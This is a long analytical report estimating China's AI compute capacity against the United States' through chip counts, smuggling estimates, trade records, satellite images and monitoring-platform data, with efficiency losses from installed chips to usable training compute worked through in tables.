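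Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory. When it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle until the numbers arrive. This slows training less than inference, because the matrix multiplications in training use each fetched number many times. But some training steps, such as updating the weights, do little arithmetic per number, so memory bandwidth limits their speed.

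Chips in a training run also wait for results from each other, and the wait depends partly on the links between them. Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes per second per H100, while PCIe 4.0, a standard connection inside servers, moves 64. At those speeds, sending 100 gigabytes of results takes 0.11 seconds over NVLink and 1.6 seconds over PCIe 4.0, and the run repeats such exchanges at every step.

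Engineers measure this loss with the linear speedup ratio, which is the cluster's speed divided by the combined speed of its machines working separately. CAICT reports ratios above 90 per cent on good networks, and 91 per cent for Moore Threads' KUAE clusters on models with 70 to 130 billion weights. The ratio can be high even when each machine runs far below its peak. If one machine alone reaches 30 per cent of its peak, a cluster with a 91 per cent ratio reaches about 27 per cent.

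Manufacturers are linking more chips into one machine to reduce traffic over slower networks. In July 2026, Huawei showed a 1,024-chip Ascend 950 system rated at 1 EFLOPS in FP8. That is about 0.5 EFLOPS in FP16, based on the ratio in Huawei's server specifications.

When one chip breaks, the whole run usually stops until engineers replace or bypass the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on its 16,384-chip cluster, about one every three hours, and traced 78 per cent to hardware. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. CAICT mistakes the 54 days for the length of the whole run, which would have taken about 78 days at 16,384 chips.

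Huawei's chips may fail more often. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips made by its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, work when they come off the production line, compared with about 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC, and that Chinese-made chips tend to have more defects.

Nvidia has refined its CUDA programming tools since 2007, while Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. Developers describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware.

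Good operators can recover much of the loss. Wang Yue of CAICT told reporters that clusters with the same hardware differ noticeably in effective compute, depending on how engineers split the work and manage network congestion, how quickly they recover from faults and how well they schedule jobs.

### Can equal exaflops hide unequal chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this with an example of two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e.

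| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips (Blackwell or newer) | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Middle tier (such as H100, Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Older or inference-oriented chips | 650,000 | about 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | about 7 million |

Nvidiana keeps its best chips in a few data centres and can train frontier models. Huaweiopolis has only a few such chips, spread across several clusters, and can't. ChinaTalk gives three reasons: older chips lack the short number formats, their memory is slower, and using more chips means exchanging more data over links that are slower than memory.

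The chip counts are imprecise. Nvidiana's top two tiers come to about 1.3 million H100e if the frontier chips are B200s, and each of its "older" chips would have to be faster than an H100 to supply the rest of the total. ChinaTalk also lists the B200 at 10 PFLOPS of dense FP8, more than twice Nvidia's figure. These problems don't affect the main point about concentration.

The argument about memory is weaker because ChinaTalk compares memory per chip, and the two countries reach the same arithmetic capacity with very different numbers of chips. The table instead compares memory per exaflop, using specifications from Blablová and Rahman and, for the H20, from Nvidia.

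| Chip | FP16, TFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Chips per FP16 exaflop | Total memory bandwidth per exaflop, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 440 | 3,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.3 | 1,010 | 3,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 | 1,330 | 4,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 1.6 | 2,660 | 4,300 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 6,760 | 27,000 |

An exaflop of Ascends has more memory bandwidth than an exaflop of B200s. But it needs three to six times as many chips, so a large model has to be split across more of them and more of the data crosses the links. Ascends also lack FP4, in which the B200 is four times as fast as in FP16.

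ChinaTalk adds that slow links can make training fail, because updates arrive late or out of step. Most developers prevent this by making every chip wait until all the results are in. Slow links then make training slower and more expensive, but don't make it fail.

The H20 is the clearest example of a chip whose FLOPS understate its usefulness. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, a chip has to read all 70 to write each token, so memory bandwidth limits an H100 to about 47 tokens per second for a single user and an H20 to about 57. The H20 is faster even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic capacity. The H100 produces more tokens in total when it serves many users at once, because each read of the weights can serve all of them. By arithmetic alone, the H20 could serve about 37 users at these speeds and the H100 about 300.

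A country with a million H20s has 148 EFLOPS on paper, the equivalent of 150,000 H100s. For training, the H20s are equivalent to about that many H100s or fewer. For inference with few simultaneous users or very long texts, they could outperform a million H100s.

### A worked example: 1,000 EFLOPS

The table starts with 1,000 EFLOPS of installed Chinese capacity and applies each step in turn. The middle column uses the most plausible value for each step, and the outer columns use values near the ends of the range supported by the evidence. Each cell gives the share for that step, followed by the EFLOPS left.

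| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Powered | 85%: 850 | 95%: 950 | 100%: 1,000 |
| In use | 30%: 255 | 60%: 570 | 85%: 850 |
| In clusters of 10,000 or more | 20%: 51 | 40%: 228 | 60%: 510 |
| Assigned to training | 27%: 14 | 50%: 114 | 70%: 357 |
| MFU | 25%: 3 | 35%: 40 | 45%: 161 |

The high result is about 47 times the low one. Neither extreme is likely, because each would require five errors in the same direction. The training share in the middle column is higher than IDC's 27 per cent because operators build large clusters mainly for training.

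Multiplying the shares is only correct if each one describes the chips left after the previous step. Big sites probably attract more customers than small ones, so if the 40 per cent cluster share describes all installed chips, the share among chips in use is higher and 40 EFLOPS is too low.

A country could also change some of these steps faster than others. Owners can move a large cluster from inference to training within days. Moving all inference in large clusters to training would double the middle result to 80 EFLOPS, and if owners also used the idle chips in those clusters for training, it would reach 133. Using scattered chips for training would require new buildings and networks. The Chinese government's scheduling platform could direct only 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, so the government can't simply order such a change through it.

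A single cluster's output over 90 days (7.776 million seconds) is easier to calculate, because it needs only one assumption, the MFU.

| Cluster | Peak, EFLOPS | Assumed MFU | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 0.49 | 40% | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 Ascend 910Bs | 3.8 | 30% | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 7.5 | 30% | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100s | 9.9 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 B200s | 22.5 | 40% | 7.0 × 10^25 |
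| Colossus, 200,000 H100s and H200s | 198 | 35% | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Ten thousand H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two months, but would need four years for Grok 4's. The 10,000-card sites that MIIT counts can train capable models, but a single site of the minimum size is far too small for a frontier run.

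### The same chain in the United States

The same kinds of losses reduce usable capacity in the United States, but power is a larger problem there than in China. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with electricity. Estimates based on sales include such chips even though they aren't in use.

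Few American chips seem to lack users once they have power. The largest cloud companies rent out chips and use them for their own models. Cluster size is also less of a constraint, because five companies own most of the stock and build large clusters, as Oracle is doing in Abilene.

Inference takes a large share here too. According to the CAICT report of April 2026, OpenAI's customers used more than 21.6 trillion tokens a day through its API in early 2026, not counting direct use of ChatGPT. The best evidence on the split is an older estimate from Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Chips that run experiments count as training chips, but they aren't available for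 the next big run unless the researchers give them up.

In the United States, 1,000 EFLOPS of installed capacity would yield about 92 EFLOPS for training if 90 per cent of chips are powered, 85 per cent of those are in use, 60 per cent of those are in large clusters, half of that capacity is used for training, and MFU is 40 per cent. That is 2.3 times the middle estimate for China. Most of the difference comes from the shares of chips in use and in large clusters, and the American values for both are assumptions not based on published measurements. With the middle Chinese value for chips in use (60 per cent), the American result would fall to 65 EFLOPS.

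## How can a national compute figure be checked from outside?

An outsider can check a national compute figure such as China's by adding up the chips that reached the country, estimating how many its AI services need, comparing trade records, or measuring data centres from satellite images. The most complete count is about 1.8 million H100 equivalents in China at the end of 2025, compared with about 1.6 million for the 1,590 EFLOPS that the government reported for that date. These methods support the rough size of the official figure, but they can't show which chips the government counts or which performance rate it uses for each chip.

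### Adding up the chips

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how many AI chips of each model had reached China, converted the counts to H100 equivalents (H100e), and added them up.

| Source of the chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Total in China | about 1,816,000 | |

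Legal imports are the best-documented part. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, and most of the chips they sold to China after October 2022 were models designed for that market, so analysts can estimate the quantities fairly directly. H20s make up almost half of the 460,000 H100e, and H800s another quarter. A100s are harder to count because Nvidia sold them worldwide and nobody outside the company knows China's share. ChinaTalk estimates that share at about 198,000 chips, or 62,000 H100e.

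Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs account for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese makers, so an error in Huawei's figures would change the total more than an error of the same percentage in all the other makers' figures combined. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but these are equal to only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk attributes the wide range for Chinese chips mostly to uncertainty about the conversion factors, especially Huawei's.

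The count has errors in both directions. It includes chips that have burnt out or are still in warehouses, but it leaves out makers with no public specifications, and its numbers for some smaller companies stop in June 2025.

ChinaTalk's headline total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes about a million that Chinese firms rent abroad. The official figure probably leaves those out, so 1.8 million is the right number to compare with it.

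### Why do smuggling estimates differ?

Smuggling is the weakest part of the count. The top of ChinaTalk's range is seven times the bottom.

ChinaTalk started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100 and ran a simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. That was 30 per cent higher than its earlier median of 240,000 because of a single criminal case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

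Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to reach a higher median of 660,000 H100e up to the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A **diversion** estimate counts chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled up the remainder, assuming that journalists and prosecutors had found about 25 per cent of all diverted chips. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

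The **resale** method estimates the number of chips from the sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied sellers by volume and added a margin for chips that buyers import without a middleman, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips.

No direct evidence supports the detection rate in the first calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33 per cent. Its range for the rate is 10 to 80 per cent, and the same known cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips at the low end as at the high end.

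The combined range also looks too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two calculations, which, as it notes, narrows the range. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two calculations are independent. But both rely on the same newspapers, and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of its medians with the earlier ones. The last two rows divide H100e by chips.

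| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e per chip in 2024 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| H100e per chip in 2025 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

Epoch AI assumes about a quarter more chips in each year, and better ones, with fewer A100s in 2024 and about half B200s or B300s in 2025. It counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e. It chose the 2025 mix partly because the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese grey market. The table also shows that ChinaTalk's total is slightly too high because it counts every chip as an H100. CNAS's mix for 2024 included weaker A100s and comes to about 103,000 H100e, so this added nearly 40,000.

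Searches of official documents find far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about half a per cent of the value of the Supermicro case. These findings almost certainly understate the problem, as C4ADS says.

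Using Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would raise ChinaTalk's total for chips in China from 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e. The change is small because better-documented categories supply most of the total.

### Counting workloads

The day after its chip count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different analyst, who worked out how many chips China's AI services need. ChinaTalk calculated it in these steps:

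| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, running around the clock | Sum of estimates for each use | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% in use | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Fewest chips that could do the work | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| All Chinese chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% in use | 2.8 million |

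The figure of 2,336 hours is based on training clusters running for four months a year at 80 per cent use. To estimate chip-hours, the analyst started with DeepSeek's published total of 2.8 million for its V3 model and raised it by half, believing that Chinese labs understate their compute. To extend the estimate to the whole country, the analyst had to assume how many runs each of about twenty other organisations does.

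The result, 2.8 million, is almost the same as the chip count including rentals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the two analysts used different data and, according to ChinaTalk, didn't share their numbers until both had finished.

Most of the total comes from the last step, which assumes the estimate covers 20 per cent of the total and so multiplies it by five. The 20 per cent came from conversations with experts and commonly quoted figures. At 30 per cent the total would be 1.9 million and at 10 per cent 5.6 million, a range wide enough to include almost any plausible chip count.

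The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 per cent as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, so chips waiting for requests or between training runs count as idle. But the 558,000 already allows for both kinds of idle chip. On average, 237,000 chips are at work on inference and about 34,000 on training (298 million chip-hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing their sum by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, half the published total.

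The 20 per cent also covers only chips China has bought, so it is better compared with the 1.8 million in China, excluding rentals.

Token counts show how uncertain the first step is. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. It also estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e. The difference may be reasonable if casual users get smaller models. Chinese services processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. At the slower rate, that would keep 7.3 million H100e busy, four times as many as were counted in the country. At the faster rate, it would need about 470,000, still twice ChinaTalk's figure for all inference.

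A demand estimate could become a good check if someone measured how many tokens Chinese providers get from each chip. For now it shows that China needs at least several hundred thousand H100e, and the official figure of 1.6 million is well above that.

### Comparing trade records

For every legal shipment between two countries, one records an export and the other records an import. A large gap between the two records suggests that someone misdescribed the goods or their destination. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

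China's record is probably more reliable in this case. Epoch AI notes that Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips subject to American export controls. A smuggler has a strong reason to deceive Malaysian customs and less reason to deceive Chinese customs.

Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of the Supermicro case with about 141,000 H100e. At the same price, the $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 180,000 H100e. That is 40 per cent of ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate and 27 per cent of Epoch AI's. This figure covers one route, and it may overlap with cases that Epoch AI already counted.

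Ordinary differences in how countries record trade could explain part of the gap, though they seldom explain a sixfold gap on their own. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't. Customs services also treat goods in transit differently, so a server that only passes through a Malaysian free-trade zone may appear in China's import statistics but not in Malaysia's export statistics.

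Customs categories are a bigger limitation because the main international code for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Growth on that scale almost certainly involves AI servers, but the category doesn't show how many, or whether they stayed in Malaysia.

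Shippers can also choose the wrong category. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport opened 72 servers declared as computer parts and found AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Without that inspection, a search of the trade data for servers would have missed the shipment.

No trade record covers chips that China makes for itself, which are half of ChinaTalk's count.

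### Lists of known clusters

Researchers can also list individual machines and add up their capacity. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, the TOP500 and reports of training runs, and estimate that they found 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The machines they found in China totalled 146 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, or 20 per cent of IDC's estimate of all AI capacity in China, up from 10 to 14 per cent in the previous four years. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses cluster data from Epoch AI, advises treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

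Dividing the list's total of 146 by its 20 per cent coverage rate can't correct the undercount, because that rate comes from a comparison with IDC and the division just gives back IDC's number. The gaps also aren't random. Pilz and colleagues found only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for China, and 8,000 of the roughly 310,000 H100-generation chips that press reports attribute to ByteDance. Chinese announcements often leave out the chip model and number format, and some development zones publish one total for several sites. Chinese institutions have also kept their newest machines off the TOP500.

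A list of known machines can show that an official total is too low. If MIIT's figure for the end of 2024 comes to about 180 EFLOPS in FP16, the 146 EFLOPS on the list made up 81 per cent of all the AI capacity in China, which isn't believable for a list with such large gaps. Three months later the official figure was 748 EFLOPS, and the list's share fell to about 20 per cent. This is further evidence that the old official series left out chips or used much lower rates, although some of the list's 146 EFLOPS may come from announcements in a shorter number format.

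### Satellite images and electricity

A large data centre needs cooling equipment on its roof or beside it, and satellites can photograph that equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI first decides which buildings are running. In images from June 2025, it saw coloured streaks on some of one building's cooling fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite records the picture. In March 2026, a second building had cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane was still overhead, so Epoch AI counted it as unfinished. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August 2026, three buildings were running.

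Epoch AI then estimates the electrical power of the computing equipment from a model of the cooling system. It infers which chips are installed from Huawei's statements and from what was available when the buildings opened. It multiplies the capacity of each building by 76 per cent, the rack occupancy rate that the local development zone reports. The result is 170 MW and 81,000 H100 equivalents, or about 80 EFLOPS in FP16.

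Each step can introduce an error. If this site has full racks, its capacity is a third higher than estimated. The chip model matters more, and satellite images can't show which chips are installed. Epoch AI assumes Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, but H100 servers drawing the same 170 MW would provide about 136,000 H100e, two-thirds more than its estimate.

The method is still useful because it relies on evidence that no ministry reports. It works for single large sites, such as Horinger or the campus in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which has an estimated 123,000 H100e and possibly belongs to ByteDance. Together, the two sites provide about 200 EFLOPS, or 8 per cent of China's official total for September 2026. An analyst would need to find dozens more sites of this size to reach the total, and would miss the chips in ordinary buildings.

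National electricity figures are a much weaker test. At Horinger's efficiency, China's official 1,590 EFLOPS would need about 3.4 GW, while the equipment in all Chinese computing centres drew about 14.5 GW in 2025. China could have four times its official AI capacity without exceeding that total, so electricity use alone could be used to detect only a very large exaggeration.

### Does the count match the official figure?

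ChinaTalk's count of 1.82 million H100e equals about 1,796 EFLOPS. The official figure of 1,590 is about 11 per cent lower, which is close for two numbers with such different origins. The official figure doesn't appear in ChinaTalk's article, and a reader brought it up in a comment afterwards, so ChinaTalk probably didn't adjust its count to fit.

The match rules out some large errors. If 1,590 EFLOPS were an FP8 total, it would equal only 0.8 million H100e, fewer than Chinese makers alone are thought to have supplied. If it were a true FP32 total, it would equal at least 3.2 million, more than the upper ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges combined (3.0 million). The official figure is therefore about the right size for FP16.

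The match doesn't show which chips the figure includes, because several definitions fit about equally well.

| Chips included | H100e | EFLOPS in FP16 | Official figure compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in China | 1.82 million | 1,796 | 11% lower |
| All chips, with Epoch AI's smuggling median | 2.02 million | 2,002 | 21% lower |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips only | 1.36 million | 1,349 | 18% higher |

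It is unclear whether operators register smuggled chips. No one has reported a Chinese rule against registering them, but a company might worry that the data would leak and lead to American sanctions.

Errors can also cancel out. If the government's register contained only 60 per cent of the chips in each category, and every operator of American chips entered the sparse rate instead of the dense one, the total would be about 1,620 EFLOPS, almost exactly the official figure.

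The date of the comparison also matters. If half of the Chinese-made chips and half of those smuggled in 2025 had arrived by June 2025, the total that month would be about 1.2 million H100e, or 1,195 EFLOPS. The official figure for June was 788 EFLOPS, two-thirds of that estimate. The official figure for December was 89 per cent of the December estimate. The rapid official growth in late 2025 may therefore partly reflect operators registering chips they already had.

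A match in December 2025 is also weak evidence that later figures are accurate. Official capacity grew by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the next nine months, more than the combined capacity of all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Chinese firms may have installed that much, but nobody has published a new count to check it against.

Both numbers could also be too high. They use the makers' peak rates, which would overstate capacity if Huawei's chips fall short of their specifications. Part of the count comes from chip companies' own reports, and a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to report large shipments. Its customers, who fill in the government's register, also have reasons to report a lot of capacity.

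### Does China's monitoring platform measure use?

China's National Data Administration has better data than any outsider. Its monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS by March 2026, CGTN reports. At the end of 2025, according to Global Times (2026), the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS. That was 7 per cent of national AI capacity at the time.

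The share of compute connected to the platform may be falling. According to 0dev, the anonymous online summary, 1.45 million of 2.45 million PFLOPS were connected in July 2026. If both numbers are right, the connected share fell from 73 to 59 per cent in four months, because operators added 570,000 PFLOPS but connected only 80,000 more. The source is weak, so this needs confirmation.

Neither agency has published the platform's technical rules, but the rules for a local platform suggest how such a system can work. In November 2025, the south-east coastal city of Xiamen issued a data specification for its own dispatch platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*. Every computing centre must send the brand, model and computing rate of each card. If the rate is a range, the operator enters the highest value. The specification doesn't require the number format. An operator who knew only that a card was an Ascend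 910B, with variants from 280 to 400 TFLOPS, would enter 400.

The specification defines the GPU "usage rate" (使用率) as the share that customers have rented. A centre with 100 PFLOPS that has leased out 50 reports 50 per cent, even if the customers run nothing. Xiamen's platform also collects the hourly utilisation of the GPUs that each customer rents, which is much closer to metering, but the operator's own software sends both measures. The encryption and digital signatures in the specification prove who sent the data and that nobody altered it on the way, but they don't prove that the cards exist.

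*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a plan published on the Shanghai government's website, describes a separate national scheme that would also work through registration. Providers would register their resources and receive an identifier for each, and a gateway would collect real-time information about operations. The gateway could monitor work that passes through it, but it would probably miss a company training its own models on its own cluster, which is how the largest developers use much of their capacity.

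The national platform most likely registers declared capacity for most of its 1.37 million PFLOPS and measures actual use for a smaller part. The National Data Administration has not published a national utilisation rate, which it could do if the platform measured use everywhere.

### What would inspection add?

A physical count can reveal that GPUs are missing, as in the Megaspeed case. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put the company's imports at 136,000 GPUs or more, but Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The import records alone looked normal, so without the inventory nobody would have known to ask about the missing 50,000. The allegation that they went to China remains unproven. C4ADS also calls for checks on buyers after the sale.

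Inspectors could check China's figure without visiting every data centre. They could count the chips at every site with more than 10,000 cards and at a random sample of the rest, read the model numbers, check whether the cards had power, and compare the results with the register. If 5 per cent of the smaller sites had badly wrong entries, a sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would not find sites that never registered.

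A register of chip serial numbers would make a national compute figure easier to check. If makers recorded the buyer of each chip and data centres recorded the serial numbers they held, a statistician could match the two lists to find chips that two centres had both reported or that a maker had sold to a company in another country. Xiamen already requires an identifier for each card, although the specification doesn't state that it must be the maker's serial number. Serial numbers would show where a chip is, but measuring how much work it does would still require metering.

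China is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, since a full list of chips would show the United States which ones were obtained in breach of its export controls. Chinese agencies could still make the figure much easier to check by publishing the number format, whether the rates are for dense computation, and the number of chips of each main type. Outsiders could then recalculate the total and compare the count for each type with sales estimates.

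## How do China and the United States compare on one scale?

In dense FP16, the United States had about 8.5 times China's official AI capacity at the end of 2025 and about 10 times as much by June 2026. Published ratios range from 5 to 16, mainly because publishers count different chips. China's 2030 target implies much slower growth than that of world chip sales so far, so the gap will probably widen.

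### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. An H100 peaks at 0.989 PFLOPS in dense FP16, so the total is easy to convert:

20 million × 0.989 PFLOPS = about 19,800 EFLOPS

China's official figure for the same date, 1,590 EFLOPS, is 8 per cent of this.

Estimates of the world total have already changed a good deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of a yearly report on AI, gives 17.1 million for the end of 2025. That figure almost certainly comes from an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, because both report 3.3-fold yearly growth. With 17.1 million as the world total, China's share at the end of 2025 would be 9.4 per cent. Epoch AI says most of its estimates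 could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The world total of 20 million H100e covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as Alibaba's T-Head, whose chips come to about 200,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count, or 1 per cent of the world total. It also includes chips that have been delivered but not installed. Assuming installation takes one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If China's 1,590 EFLOPS covers only installed machines, it should be compared with the 16 million, which makes China's share 10 per cent.

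### The American share

Epoch AI attributes 71 per cent of world compute to the five largest American owners. That is 14.2 million H100e, or about 14,000 EFLOPS, but part of it is in other countries. China's official figure seems to count chips by location, so the American figure should too.

Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives yearly shares from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. The American share of the whole stock was therefore about 68 or 69 per cent:

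(1/3 × 61.5%) + (2/3 × 72%) = 68.5%

This comes to 13.7 million H100e, or about 13,500 EFLOPS. Dividing by China's 1,590 gives a ratio of 8.5.

For a more recent comparison, the world stock in June 2026 can be estimated in two ways. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate the stock would have reached about 33 million H100e by June. Epoch AI also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which gives about 31 million. If the world total was 32 million and the American share was 72 per cent, the United States had about 22,800 EFLOPS, or 10.4 times China's official June figure of 2,185.

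However, the official figure may have become too low by then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the compute sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent. That would be up to 3.2 million H100e, while the official 2,185 EFLOPS equals 2.2 million. Epoch AI's shares alone give a US-to-China ratio of about 7. The sales data and the official figure were fairly close in December 2025, but six months later the sales-based estimate was up to 45 per cent higher.

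Expressed as a delay, the ratio puts China two years behind the United States. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100e worldwide by June 2024. The United States had about 2.2 million of them, which is what China officially had in June 2026.

Single companies and sites now have capacities large enough to compare with China's. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of the chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 1,980 EFLOPS, nearly five times the increase in China's official figure in the same quarter. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee has about 1.2 million H100e, judging by Epoch AI's statement that Huawei's Horinger site has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. That is about 44 per cent of China's official total for September.

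### Why published ratios differ

The lowest ratio in wide use comes from known clusters. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, the United States had about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5. Epoch AI gives the same shares for May 2025. Although the data omit many Chinese clusters, China's share is larger than the 10 per cent in Epoch AI's sales data. The data also omit some American clusters, and some Chinese announcements probably use a shorter number format. The date also matters, because most of the world's chips are newer than the data.

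RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) states that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China. Its chart gives the United States a 77 per cent share and China 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4. The commentary doesn't explain the discrepancy or describe how the shares were estimated. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States.

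Comparing by ownership gives a much higher ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the leading American cloud companies. Google alone owned about 25 per cent. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

Two other comparisons cover spending and training compute rather than the stock of chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. It also cites an Institute for Progress analysis that uses a 16-fold American advantage in compute for training the leading models.

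| Source | United States and China | Ratio | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 75% and 15% | 5 | Known clusters, by location, spring 2025 |
| RAND, chart | 77% and 12% | 6.4 | Total compute, 2025 |
| Epoch AI, location | 72% and about 10% | about 7 | Chips sold from 2022 to June 2026 |
| Heffernan, spending | $764 billion and $102 billion | 7.5 | Projected spending by the largest companies in 2026 |
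| Sales estimate and official figure | 13,500 and 1,590 EFLOPS | 8.5 | Chips in each country, December 2025 |
| RAND, text | not stated | roughly 10 | Total compute, 2025 |
| Epoch AI, ownership | 71% and just over 5% | about 14 | Chips that companies own, December 2025 |
| Heffernan, training | not stated | 16 | Compute for training leading models |

CAICT's shares for 2023, which start from server shipments, give a ratio of only 1.3, but they are older and probably overrate Chinese servers.

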